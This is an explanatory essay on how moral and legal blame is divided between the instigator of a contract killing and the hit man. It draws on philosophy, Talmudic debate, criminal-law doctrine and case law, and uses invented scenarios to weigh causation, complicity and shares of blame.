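# Ordering a Killing and Carrying It Out: How Blame Is Divided Between the Instigator and the Hit Man

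## Who does what in a commissioned killing, and what is being compared?

In a contract killing, or murder for hire, one person kills someone because another person has asked for it and promised something in return, usually money. Few people doubt that both are to blame, and a court can convict both, but how much blame each deserves is less clear. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* that ordinary people tend to blame the killer somewhat more, while American and British criminal law generally treats the person who ordered the killing as at least as culpable.

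Most known cases of contract killing are more domestic than the ones in films, which involve gangsters and professionals. In *Contract Killings in Australia*, Mouzos and Venditto (2003) collected 163 completed and attempted contract killings from 1989 to 2002. The most common motive was the end of a relationship (19 per cent), while money accounted for 16 per cent. But nearly all the relationship cases were attempts that the police had stopped, and half of the completed killings were still unsolved, so successful contract killings may look rather different.

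We use one invented case throughout. Carol wants her brother Victor dead so that she will inherit. Ben introduces her to Dan, and Carol pays Dan 20,000 pounds to kill Victor. Sal sells Dan a gun. Dan shoots and kills Victor. We first assume that Carol, Ben, Dan and Sal all know what the money and the gun are for, that nobody has threatened or tricked anybody, and that Dan could have said no. The fee is realistic. Pacific Standard's *How Do Hitmen Operate?* gives 15,180 pounds as the average asking price in a study of British cases.

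### The tasks

Someone who murders alone does the whole job. In Carol's case several people do it between them, and it helps to list the parts:

- wanting the death (Carol, for the inheritance)
- deciding that it will happen (Carol, though Dan must also decide to be the one who does it)
- planning the time, place and method (Dan, as it happens)
- recruiting (Carol makes the offer, Ben finds the man)
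- supplying (Sal the gun, Carol the money)
- killing (Dan)

Any of these can occur without the others. A business rival might want Victor dead for years and do nothing about it. People most often confuse planning with ordering, perhaps because the word "mastermind" covers both. Carol could pay Dan and tell him she does not want to know the details, in which case she orders the killing without planning it. Or Ben could work out Victor's daily route and the best place to wait for him, and sell this to Carol without caring whether she uses it, in which case he has planned a killing that he did not order.

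Studies also differ in who does the planning. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) divides the labour between a "decider" and an "implementer", and the implementer thinks about where, when and how. In the story Cheung and her co-workers gave participants, the instigator supplies specific instructions for the attack and tells the other man to make it look like an accident. Because the two instigators do different things, a judgment about one may not apply to the other.

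### The words

"Principal" is a confusing word in this literature. In criminal law it usually means the person who does the deed (Dan), but in business it means the person on whose behalf somebody else acts (Carol, with Dan as her agent). In one chapter of *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) uses it first for the person who commits the crime and later for the person at whose behest an agent acts. Statutes in Britain and the United States add to the confusion by allowing courts to punish a helper "as a principal".

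Carol is the *instigator*, the person who orders, hires or persuades another to commit the wrong. Dan is the *killer*, the person who carries out the killing, and he is also a *hit man* because he does it for pay. *Exposing the British Hitman*, by MacIntyre, Wilson and colleagues, defines a hit man as someone who accepts an order to kill; here the term also implies a fee. Ben and Sal are *enablers*, who help without ordering or killing. *Complicity* means being answerable for a wrong that another person carries out, because one took part in it. In law, an *accomplice* is a person guilty of a crime through helping or encouraging the one who commits it.

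An *intention* is what a person aims at, as an end or as a means. Carol and Dan both intend Victor's death, because she cannot inherit and he cannot earn his fee unless Victor dies. A *motive* is the person's reason for pursuing that aim, such as money, hatred, fear or mercy. Carol's motive is the inheritance and Dan's is the 20,000 pounds.

Mouzos and Venditto point out that prosecutors can secure a murder conviction without proving a motive, but that proving one helps them show that the accused intended to kill. In a contract killing, detectives also use the motive to find the organiser, since the hit man usually has no previous connection to the victim.

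### Four things that "worse" can mean

The question of who is worse, Carol or Dan, could be about any of four things. *Wrongness* is how seriously an act goes against what the person ought to have done. *Causal contribution* is how much the act did to cause the death. *Blameworthiness* is how much moral blame the person deserves for the wrong, which depends on such things as what they knew and intended and how free they were to refuse. *Deserved punishment* is how severely it would be just to punish them for it.

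These often vary together, but they don't have to. A taxi driver who takes Dan to Victor's street, suspecting nothing, contributes to the death but deserves no blame. If Victor has a fatal heart attack an hour before Dan arrives, Carol has contributed nothing to his death, but hiring Dan was just as wrong. A man who kills while delusional has done something terrible but may deserve little blame. Someone who betrays a friend may deserve a great deal of blame but no prison term.

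People seem to draw at least some of these distinctions in ordinary judgment. Cushman (2008) compared the effects of consequence, causation, belief and desire on moral judgment. People judged whether an act was wrong mainly by the agent's state of mind, but when assigning blame and punishment they also considered whether the agent had caused the harm. So two people could agree that Carol and Dan acted equally wrongly, and one of them could still blame Dan more because he fired the shot. The finding doesn't settle whether people are right to judge this way.

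### Two comparisons

"Is it worse to order a killing or to do it yourself?" could be a question about two people or about two ways the same person might act. In the first case, the question is whether Carol is more to blame than Dan. In the second, it is whether Carol is less to blame for hiring Dan than she would be if she had shot Victor herself.

Even if Carol would have been worse had she pulled the trigger, it doesn't follow that Dan, who did pull it, is worse than Carol. People who confuse these comparisons usually start from the feeling that it takes a special callousness to look at your own brother and shoot him. The conclusion would follow only if Dan were like Carol in every other respect. But Victor is not Dan's brother, the killing was not his idea, and without Carol, Dan might never have heard of Victor.

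Some invented blame scores out of 100 show how the two comparisons differ. Suppose that Carol deserves 90 for hiring Dan and would deserve 95 for shooting Victor herself, while Dan deserves 80. Then hiring is the less blameworthy way for Carol to act, but she is still more to blame than Dan. Suppose instead that Carol deserves 90 either way and Dan, who has done this five times before, deserves 95. Then Carol's choice of method makes no difference to her blame, and Dan is more to blame than she is.

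Bazargan-Forward compares two ways of causing a death. In the first, a person asks a friend to kill an innocent enemy, reckoning that there is a 60 per cent chance the friend will do it. In the second, the same person builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. The enemy dies in both cases. Bazargan-Forward holds that the person is liable on exactly the same basis in each, having committed a culpable act that caused a death. Because the odds are equal, anyone who disagrees has to explain why it matters that the friend, unlike the machine, decides for himself.

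The pair does not fully settle Carol's case, because her alternative to hiring Dan was to fire the gun herself. That might have had a better than 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and she would have had to face her brother. Bazargan-Forward allows that such differences can matter when comparing a person who contributes to a wrong with the person who commits it. A lower chance that the wrong will follow may make the contributor's act less wrongful. And someone who does a gruesome thing face to face with the victim reveals vicious traits that we cannot safely ascribe to a person further back in the chain.

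### Shares and levels

Saying that Carol and Dan are to blame "fifty-fifty" may mean that there is a fixed amount of blame for Victor's death and each has half. Or it may mean only that they are equally to blame, in which case both could be fully to blame.

Some things, such as compensation, come in fixed amounts. If a court awards Victor's children 300,000 pounds for their loss, each pound Carol pays reduces what Dan owes by a pound. Prison works differently, because a life sentence for Carol doesn't shorten the sentence Dan can receive. Blame seems more like prison. Carol is blameworthy because of what she did, what she knew and what she wanted, and none of that changes when we learn that Dan is a bad man too.

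Another argument against treating blame as a fixed amount is that it leads to absurd results. Indiana University's *Who is responsible*, a short essay that starts from Shirley Jackson's story of a village stoning, supposes that 300 villagers split the blame for a death equally, so that each bears one three-hundredth of it and nobody is guilty of murder. A would-be murderer could exploit this by recruiting a million people to each drop one grain of sand into the pit where his rival is lying. The essay concludes that everyone who knowingly joins in is equally and fully responsible.

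The argument works well against dividing blame by the number of participants, but the claim that they are "equally" to blame is harder to accept. Adding participants may not reduce anyone's blame, but some may still be more to blame than others. Perhaps Ben is less to blame than Carol because he only made an introduction, but his involvement does not reduce her blame. Other people's involvement can change the facts about Carol, for instance by leaving her a smaller part to play. Her blame might then be lower because of what she did, not because the others had taken on some of it.

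"Fully to blame" can refer to the scope of blameworthiness (what a person is to blame for) or to its degree (how much). Collins and de Haan (2021) draw this distinction in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* and describe three possible rules about scope for harms that several people do together. Under the Portion Principle, Carol would be to blame only for the hiring and Dan only for the shooting. Under the Overlap Principle, Carol would also be to blame for some of what Dan did. Under the Full Scope Principle, each would be to blame for the whole harm. They argue that influence over another person produces overlap. On their view, if I want a competitor dead and persuade you to help, you are still to blame for your contribution, and so am I.

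Scope limits degree but does not fix it. In an example with invented numbers, Collins and de Haan suggest that a person who takes part in a two-person wallet theft might be blameworthy to a degree between 1 and 20, and a person who contributes to a genocide to a degree between 2,000 and 3,000. The harm the group does sets the range, and facts about the person's own agency determine where they fall within it. So a thief who answers for a whole theft is still far less blameworthy than someone who answers for a small part of a genocide. Carol and Dan took part in the same killing, so on this view they fall in the same range, but not necessarily at the same point.

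Shares and levels of blame can give different answers even when they rest on the same judgments. Suppose Carol and Dan each deserve a level of 90 out of 100, Ben 60 and Sal 40. Carol's share is her level divided by the total for everyone on the list.

| Who is on the list | Carol's level | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|
| Carol and Dan | 90 | 50% |
| Carol, Dan and Ben | 90 | 37.5% |
| Carol, Dan, Ben and Sal | 90 | 32% |
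| Carol and Dan, if Dan has a partial excuse and deserves only 45 | 90 | 67% |
| Carol alone, if she shoots Victor herself and deserves no more for it | 90 | 100% |

Carol's share of the blame varies between 32 and 100 per cent, while her level of blame stays the same. Someone thinking in shares could mistakenly conclude that Dan's excuse made Carol worse, because it raised her share.

Experimenters have used both kinds of scale, and the choice affects how their results look. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) is an earlier report of the experiment with the instigator's instructions. It gives the average ratings of 90 British participants, who could rate each man's blame freely from 0 to 100. Both averages were near the top of the scale, at 91.0 for the killer and 83.4 for the instigator. Converting them to shares gives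 52 and 48 per cent, which no longer shows that participants blamed both men heavily. Average ratings of 12 and 11 would give the same shares.

Measuring blame in shares is especially misleading when comparing killing someone oneself with hiring a killer. A lone murderer always has 100 per cent of the blame, because there is nobody to share it with. If Carol hires Dan to kill her brother, her share has to fall, and if the two are equally to blame it falls to 50 per cent. This happens before anyone has given a reason to think that hiring a killer is less blameworthy than killing him herself.

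## Can the instigator be to blame for a killing that another person freely chose to commit?

Anyone who asks whether Carol or Dan is more to blame for Victor's death assumes that Carol is at least partly to blame. Someone might deny this because Dan is a sane adult who knew what the money was for and could have turned it down. Carol did something wicked by making the offer, but perhaps she is to blame only for that, and Dan alone is to blame for the killing.

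Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, held that nobody is responsible for another person's conduct, and he could think of no ethical principle more certain. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, suspects that Lewis would also have denied that people are responsible for outcomes, because Lewis wanted to judge people's moral worth without regard to their outward actions. If that was his reason, it applies equally to Carol and Dan, and each would be to blame for what they willed but not for the death.

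### The autonomy doctrine

Lawyers have a narrower rule, the autonomy doctrine, under which a free and deliberate act by a second person breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed it in their book *Causation in the Law*. They held that the first person is normally not responsible for the harm if the second person's intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed", and if the second person means to exploit the situation but is not acting in concert with the first. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams wrote in 1989 that I can urge you to do something and tell you that it will pay, but I don't cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil, because your decision starts a new chain of causation.

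Williams accepted that scientists can study human behaviour as the effect of causes, but his point was about responsibility. Holding Dan responsible seems to mean treating the killing as having started with his decision. If it started with Carol, Dan begins to look like her tool. Anyone who wants to blame them both fully then has to explain how one act can be entirely his and also hers.

*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, describes the best-known British application, *R v Kennedy*. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque had made a voluntary and informed decision. Kennedy could not be guilty as an accomplice either, because Bosque had committed no crime that Kennedy could be a party to.

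Dan, unlike Bosque, committed a crime, and Carol is guilty of murder by way of his guilt. Williams argued that lawyers invented accomplice liability because they did not regard the instigator as causing the crime. "Principals cause, accomplices encourage", he wrote, and in his sense of the word Dan is the principal. Hart and Honoré's formula doesn't help Carol, because she and Dan are acting in concert. To clear her morally, someone would have to accept the lawyers' premise about free acts but ignore the rules on accomplices that go with it.

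The premise is also weaker than it looks, because courts have struggled to apply it consistently, as du Bois-Pedain (2021) shows in *Novus Actus and Beyond*. In one case, a suspect used a hostage as a shield and a police officer shot the hostage. The officer's act was voluntary and culpable enough for a negligence claim, but it did not break the link between the suspect and the death. In a more recent case, *Field*, a man who stood to inherit encouraged his victim to drink large amounts of whisky, intending it to kill him. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because he did not know that the drink was meant to kill him. Du Bois-Pedain thinks that courts are weighing several things, including what the first person foresaw and intended, and that whether the second person acted freely cannot by itself explain the results.

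### Vicarious guilt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg insisted that there is "no such thing as vicarious guilt". An employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for damage that an employee did, but guilt can't pass from one person to another in this way.

Feinberg's view of vicarious guilt does not support Carol. Gardner (2007) explains in *Complicity and Causality* that vicarious responsibility means having to answer for another person's wrong whether or not one took part in it. People often confuse this with complicity, which requires taking part. Carol took part, so if she is guilty of Victor's death, her guilt rests on what she wanted and did, and none of it is transferred from Dan. Blomberg agrees with Feinberg about vicarious guilt and still thinks that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does. Feinberg also criticized the autonomy doctrine, and du Bois-Pedain builds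 on his criticism.

### "Whose words should be listened to?"

In Jewish law an agent's act normally counts as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can, for instance, betroth a woman through an agent. The rabbis of the Talmud made an exception for wrongdoing. Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, an annotated translation of the passage, explains that when the master (God) forbids something and the pupil (a human being) asks for it, the agent should obey the master. An agent who obeys the pupil instead has acted on his own account. So if someone sends a competent adult with a fire and it does damage, only the agent is liable.

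Hadran's *Kiddushin 43* gives the rabbis' ruling that if a person says to his agent, "Go kill a person", the killer is liable and the sender is exempt. This followed their general rule. They treated the misuse of property consecrated to the Temple as a special case, in which the sender commits the offence if the agent follows his instructions.

In the same passage, Shammai the Elder dissents, holding in the name of the prophet Haggai that the sender is liable and citing the case of King David. As My Jewish Learning's *Kiddushin 43* retells it, David had made Bathsheba pregnant while her husband, Uriah, was away at war. He wrote to his general, Joab, telling him to put Uriah where the fighting was fiercest and then fall back. The Ammonites killed Uriah, and the prophet Nathan told David, "Him you have slain with the sword of the children of Ammon."

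The disagreement may be smaller than it first appears. The rabbis considered whether Shammai meant only that the sender is liable before Heaven, though no human court can punish him. But then the other side would have to believe that a man who orders a murder is innocent even before Heaven, which the rabbis wouldn't accept. They concluded that on this reading both sides hold the sender liable before Heaven but disagree about whether he faces a great judgment or a small one. Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Gimmel, Part 3* takes this to mean that Shammai holds him fully responsible and the others hold him less responsible. The rabbis also offered readings in which David was a special case, and one in which he did nothing punishable because Uriah was a rebel.

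In a passage quoted by Aish, Maimonides, the medieval codifier, writes that "the sin of murder is on his hands" when someone hires a killer, and that the hirer deserves death by Heaven, although a court cannot execute him. In his view, then, Carol's legal exemption does not remove her moral guilt.

The rabbis' reason also fits hit men poorly. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* describes one way to understand it, which is that the sender could expect the agent to obey God and refuse, so he can't have been serious when he gave the order. The Rema, a sixteenth-century authority, accordingly cited the view that the rule does not cover an agent who is known to break the law. The Shakh, a later commentator, disagreed because he based the rule on scripture, not on this reasoning. If the rule does rest on this reasoning, it does not cover Carol, because she would hardly pay Dan 20,000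 pounds if she expected him to refuse.

Perhaps the reason is simply that Dan ought to have obeyed God. That defeats the excuse that he was only doing what Carol asked, but it doesn't excuse Carol. Dan should have refused, but that is an odd defence for Carol to offer, since she is the one who asked him.

### Blomberg's symmetry argument

Bazargan-Forward's comparison of a friend with a killing machine already suggested that the instigator need not be less to blame because the killer acted freely. Blomberg develops a fuller argument from two cases, with characters loosely based on the series *The Wire*.

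In *Lone Killer*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tracks him down and aims a handgun at him, knowing that a shot has a 0.8 chance of killing him. He fires and Mouzone dies.

In *Testimony*, Stringer again wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of a robber called Omar, who thinks the lover died in an accidental fall from a balcony. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar wants revenge, though he could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him dead.

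Blomberg starts with what he calls basic actions, the things that a person does directly, such as making a decision or bending a finger. A person is responsible for such an action if:

- the person has direct control over it and does it freely
- the person knows what he is doing
- the person knows its moral significance
- the person can feel and understand moral emotions, such as guilt and indignation
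- the desires behind it are the person's own, and not the product of manipulation that bypassed his reasoning

Blomberg claims only that these five conditions are together enough, so a critic who thinks one of them is unnecessary can still accept the argument. For the person to be blameworthy as well, the action must be wrong and must show ill will, indifference or a lack of concern for others or morality.

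Stringer can meet all of these conditions in *Lone Killer*, but so far they make him blameworthy only for bending his finger. He has no control over what happens after that, and a bird could fly into the path of the bullet. Still, people blame him for the killing and care little about how he moved his finger. So blame must somehow pass from the basic action to its results.

Blomberg adapts a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio to explain how the instigator can be to blame for the killing. Suppose a person is to blame for an action at least partly because he intended and foresaw that it would probably lead to a certain outcome. If the outcome then comes about in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, he is also to blame for the outcome and for bringing it about. The principle doesn't cover flukes, such as when Stringer's shot misses and the noise makes a passing driver swerve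 into Mouzone.

In *Testimony*, Stringer's basic action is moving his tongue, lips and vocal cords. He does this freely, knowing what he is doing, and out of ill will towards Mouzone. He intends and foresees that his words will lead Omar to kill, and they do so in the way he expected, so the principle applies just as it did to the gun. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. By "fully" he means that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the badness of what he intended and foresaw.

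Omar is also fully to blame, but this does not reduce Stringer's blame. Stringer may even deserve extra blame for corrupting Omar. Blomberg does not think the two must be equally to blame for the killing. If Omar is crueller than Stringer had reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for that cruelty.

The argument assumes that the results of an action can affect a person's blame. Blomberg doesn't defend this assumption, which Lewis would have rejected. But he notes that someone who judges people only by what they try to do could still judge Stringer the same way in both cases, since Stringer is trying to bring about the same death.

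### Did Stringer kill Mouzone?

It sounds wrong to say that Stringer killed Mouzone in *Testimony*. Some philosophers think that a person hasn't killed someone if another person's intentional act came between what they did and the death. Blomberg can agree, because he claims only that Stringer is to blame for Omar's killing of Mouzone. Who carried out a killing is a separate question from who is morally responsible for it. "I didn't do it" is usually a good excuse because people who say it truthfully usually had no part in the matter. Carol could truthfully say that she never touched the gun, but that would do little to excuse her.

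People don't use the verb "kill" consistently when one person orders a death and another carries it out. Blomberg asks whether Stalin killed Trotsky, and many people would say yes, although Ramón Mercader drove the ice axe into Trotsky's head. Nathan told David that he had slain Uriah, although David was in Jerusalem and an Ammonite wielded the sword. So very little about Carol's blame can depend on whether "Carol killed Victor" is good English.

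### Objections to the argument

Some believers in free will hold that nothing can cause a free decision. If they are right, Stringer's words did not cause Omar to kill, and Blomberg's principle does not apply. Blomberg replies that this view makes ordinary exchanges hard to explain. When a stranger asks you the way to the station and you tell him, his question is surely among the causes of your answer, yet you answered freely. A cause can make a choice likely without forcing it. In another of Blomberg's examples, Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if Omar does nothing, the poison is still a cause of the death. Stringer can also predict what Omar will do from knowing his character, without taking away Omar's choice. Blomberg's reply seems right, because Carol's payment would have been pointless if money could not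 influence a free decision.

A more technical worry is about what an action is. Donald Davidson argued that, strictly speaking, people only ever move their bodies and nature does the rest. On this view, Omar's killing of Mouzone is a movement of Omar's finger, and Stringer could be responsible for it only as an outcome of something he did. That may sound like second-class responsibility. Blomberg thinks it sounds that way because people who are to blame for outcomes have usually been careless, like a bodyguard whose employer dies because he fell asleep at his post, whereas Stringer wasn't careless. A drunk driver who loses control of his car and runs people over is normally guilty of recklessness, but if he got drunk in order to run them over, his lack of control at the moment of impact would not make him any less to blame.

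This works as a defence of how much Blomberg blames Stringer. It gives less support to the claim in the title of Blomberg's paper, that Stringer is responsible for Omar's action itself and not just for the outcome that Omar acted. Blomberg puts little weight on this distinction. He says he has no substantive disagreement with someone who blames Stringer as much for that outcome as they would if Stringer had shot Mouzone himself. This section doesn't need to settle the distinction either, because the question here is how much blame Carol deserves.

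The objection about control is harder to dismiss. Omar, unlike a gun, might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Philosophers call a causal connection sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would have broken it, and robust if they would not. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that a person is responsible for a result only if, of all the earlier events, his behaviour is its most robust cause. When a free person acts, the most robust cause is typically that person's own intention. That would make Omar, but not Stringer, responsible for the killing.

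Blomberg replies that people can be dependable. Omar may be so set on avenging anyone he loves that very little would stop him. More importantly, Blomberg argues, an instigator isn't excused just because the connection between the act and the death is sensitive, meaning that small changes would have broken it. Someone who kills with a contraption that has dozens of small steps, all of which have to go right, is still a murderer. Blomberg also uses Alfred Mele's thought experiment about Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a zygote so that the resulting adult will decide, thirty years later, to do what she wants. If she wants a killing, she seems responsible for it, although almost any change along the way would have prevented it. She knows that no such change will happen. Blomberg concludes that responsibility depends on whether a person can foresee and intend the path from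 the act to the death.

The contraption cases support the point better than the Diana case, because Diana's creature may not be free at all, as Blomberg admits, and no real instigator can see thirty years ahead. The replies show that a person can be fully to blame without robust control, but not that poor control never matters. *Testimony* and *Lone Killer* are evenly matched because Blomberg set both chances at 0.8, a figure that already allows for Omar changing his mind. A lower chance may make an instigator's act less wrongful, as Bazargan-Forward allows, but that is no reason to excuse instigators in general.

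Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in *Testimony*, and if the autonomy doctrine reflects a moral truth, his argument must have gone wrong somewhere. He answers with a variant called *Deception*, in which the beloved's death really was an accident and Stringer uses fabricated evidence to persuade Omar that Mouzone was the murderer. The chance of success is again 0.8, and Omar again shoots Mouzone. Blomberg expects most people to blame Stringer for the killing. But Stringer intends and foresees the same thing when he tells the truth, so it is hard to see how the truth could excuse him. The law may still have good reason not to convict him, because a court can't easily tell what Stringer knew and wanted when he told Omar a true fact, while lies, threats and orders are usually evidence of both.

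That is a fair explanation of how a sensible rule could free a guilty man. The comparison with *Deception* is less convincing. Lying to Omar wrongs him, but telling him who murdered the person he loved doesn't obviously do so, and he may have a right to know. Blomberg's conditions require the basic action to be wrong, so on his account telling Omar the truth must be wrong because of the death that Stringer intends and foresees. Someone who doubts that a bad intention can make a permissible disclosure wrong could reject the argument at this point, and Blomberg doesn't fully answer that objection.

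### What an order and a payment add

In *Testimony*, Stringer passes on a fact but doesn't hire anyone, and Omar kills for a reason of his own. Carol's case differs in ways that make her easier to blame.

Carol's basic action, offering Dan 20,000 pounds to kill Victor, is plainly wrong. Dan had no right to that offer, whereas Omar may have had a right to the truth. Carol also gives Dan his reason to kill. He has no quarrel with Victor and would gain nothing from the death without the fee. Since Carol has no authority over him, her order without the money would be little more than a request.

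Blomberg observes that an agreement or chain of command also normally makes another person's actions more robust and easier to foresee, which weakens the objection about control. In *Authority*, another of his cases, Stringer leads a criminal organisation and commands a junior member, Roland, to kill Mouzone. Blomberg considers it fairly uncontroversial that Stringer is responsible for that killing. Theorists of complicity disagree about why. Bazargan-Forward thinks the agreement matters in itself, because it authorises the killer to act on the instigator's behalf, while Blomberg thinks it matters because it lets the instigator foresee what will happen.

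Carol's guilt therefore doesn't depend on *Testimony*. Someone could excuse Stringer because he only told the truth, and still hold Carol fully to blame for Victor's death. It would be much harder to blame Stringer for a killing he set off with a true story but excuse Carol, who asked for a killing and paid for it.

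## What ties the instigator to the killing: causing it, sharing its purpose or having authority over it?

Blomberg's argument about Stringer gives a reason to think that Carol can be fully to blame for what Dan freely does. Carol started the events that led to Victor's death, joined Dan in a plan, and got a promise from him. Any of these might make her responsible for the death, and it is hard to tell which one matters when they all occur together.

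Three changes to the story separate them:

- *Already Resolved*: Dan has decided to kill Victor for another client, who is paying more. He takes Carol's money as well, promises her that he will do it, and carries out the plan he already had.
- *Lost Order*: Carol sends the money and her instructions by a courier, who pockets the money and tells nobody. Dan kills Victor anyway, over a quarrel of his own.
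- *Provocation*: Carol pays nothing and asks for nothing. She truthfully tells Dan that Victor once informed on him to the police, knowing that Dan will kill him for it.

### Causing the killing

Perhaps Carol is to blame simply because she helped to cause Victor's death. Gardner holds that people are complicit in a wrong only if they help to cause it, and he treats paying a hit man as an easy example. Dan could still change his mind after Carol gives the go-ahead, but Gardner compares this to the wind changing after someone has thrown a ball. Either change could prevent the result, but that possibility doesn't show that Carol or the thrower caused nothing.

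Gardner still denies that Carol killed Victor. Roughly, he defines killing as causing a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. If a parent goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food, the parent kills the child. But if the parent fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most complicit. Gardner calls killing "nonproxyable", a word he takes from the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish, because nobody can do it through another person. Calling Carol the killer would deny Dan's part as a responsible agent.

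Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, doubts that the law needs a separate category for people like Carol. He thinks that every completed crime committed by action consists in causing a forbidden result. To kill is to cause a death, and even theft involves causing the stolen thing to move. As Kaiserman (2021) explains in *Against Accomplice Liability*, if people who help or encourage a killing also cause the death, and killing is just causing a death, then Carol killed Victor. A court could then convict her of murder for what she did herself, without relying on Dan's guilt.

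This kind of argument works only if causation passes along a chain, so that if Carol causes Dan to cause a death, she also causes the death. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, denies that this always holds. He accepts only that a contribution to a contribution is itself a contribution, and thinks there are many kinds of contribution. One person may procure a death that another inflicts. Moore suspects that nobody can treat procuring and inflicting as different kinds of causation without exempting human choices from causal laws. Gardner replies that he does not believe human choices are exempt. His distinction is based on the idea that we answer directly for our own acts, and for other people's acts only to the extent that ours contribute to them.

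This dispute affects what a court should convict Carol of, but it has little bearing on whether she is to blame. Moore and Gardner both think her offer helped cause the death. Bazargan-Forward adds that if I pay you to lie, only you have lied, but my intentionally bringing about the lie is morally equivalent to telling it.

Kadish disagreed with both of them and, like Glanville Williams, denied that an accomplice causes the crime. As Bazargan-Forward explains his view, a cause makes its effect happen, whereas we can only influence another person's free choice, by making it more likely. Kadish required more than an attempt at influence. The accomplice's act had to be one that "could have contributed" to the crime, meaning that without it the killer might not have acted as he did.

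Bazargan-Forward objects that this view treats free choices as uncaused events, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that choices depend on what happens in our brains. Kaiserman thinks Kadish came very close to describing a cause and had too strict an idea of what a cause is. Kaiserman seems right in Carol's case. Kadish would blame her because Dan might not have killed Victor without her offer, and most people would call that a cause.

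### How large was her contribution?

Kaiserman's own account keeps some of Kadish's idea. He distinguishes causing a death from contributing to the causing of it. Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett, for example, wrote the novel *Good Omens* together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored it more than Gaiman did, but he might have contributed more to the authoring. Kaiserman thinks causes work the same way. Several events together cause an effect if they were jointly enough for it in the circumstances and none was superfluous. An event that was enough by itself caused the effect outright, while events that were enough only together each contributed to causing it.

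Dan's shot was enough by itself to kill Victor, assuming such things as a working gun. Carol's offer was not enough, because Dan could reasonably have turned it down, and Victor's death also required Dan's readiness to kill for money. If Carol had threatened to kill Dan unless he killed Victor, Kaiserman would say that she caused the death outright, because Dan would have had no reasonable alternative.

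To measure a contribution, Kaiserman takes the probability of the effect given that event and divides it by the sum of the same probabilities for all the events that together caused the effect. If the only two events are Carol's offer and Dan's readiness, the formula is:

Carol's contribution = P(death | offer) ÷ [P(death | offer) + P(death | readiness)]

Suppose hit men are fairly easy to find but few people other than Carol would pay to have Victor killed. Given Carol's offer, the chance that Victor dies is 0.6. Given only that Dan is ready to kill for money, it is 0.2. Carol's contribution is then 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. Now suppose Dan is almost the only hit man around but Victor has many rich enemies, so the two probabilities are reversed. Carol's contribution drops to 25 per cent.

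Kaiserman holds that, other things being equal, the person who contributes more is more responsible. This makes Dan fully responsible for the death and Carol partially responsible, but responsibility also depends on how freely and how culpably each acted. Kaiserman would reserve murder convictions for people who cause a death outright and convict Carol of a new crime, intentionally contributing to a causing of death. He thinks it wrong to convict anyone of a crime that somebody else committed.

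The idea that involvement comes in degrees, and that courts should say so, is attractive, but the formula is less so. Carol does the same thing in both calculations, and it is hard to see why it should count in her favour that other people would have paid to have her brother killed. The contributions must also add up to one, so involving more people tends to reduce each person's part. Kaiserman denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity, but among people who merely contribute, the formula brings back the problem with treating blame as shares.

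In Kaiserman's example *Joint Sabotage*, two people acting independently tamper with the same car. One cuts the brakes and the other disconnects the steering wheel, and the driver dies in a crash that would not have happened without both. Kaiserman concludes that each is only partially responsible for the death. Under his proposed law, neither would therefore be guilty of murder, even if each had set out to kill the driver.

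### Taking part in the plan

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, agrees that someone who hires a hit man causes the killing if the hit man has no other interest in the target, but he is more concerned with accomplices who make no difference. His main example is the American government lawyers who argued in memoranda after the attacks of September 2001 that laws against torture did not protect many detainees. Kutz thinks that many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to approve them, but he still regards the lawyers as tainted. A simpler example is a person who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. The law treats the supplier as an accomplice even if the burglar never needs the second set.

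In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz bases this kind of responsibility on what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something people do together. Carol has one, since paying is her part of the plan and shooting is Dan's. On this view, she would be to blame for the killing even if her part had made no difference. Kutz still thinks that causation helps to justify having a law of complicity, and that each accomplice must at least have done something that might have made a difference.

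Gardner objects that someone whose assistance doesn't help the killer has only tried to help. Kaiserman gives the example of a woman who sells a man a gun, knowing that he means to kill someone with it. He loses the gun on the way home and stabs his victim instead. The seller tried to help him kill but didn't succeed. Kaiserman argues that if the law distinguishes between killing and trying to kill, it should also distinguish between helping a killer and trying to help one.

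Both sides discuss an Alabama case from 1894, *State v. Tally*. Four brothers rode to another town to kill a man, and somebody was about to telegraph him a warning. Tally told the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the man, but the court held that Tally was an accomplice to the murder. The judges said it was enough that his help had deprived the victim of "a single chance of life".

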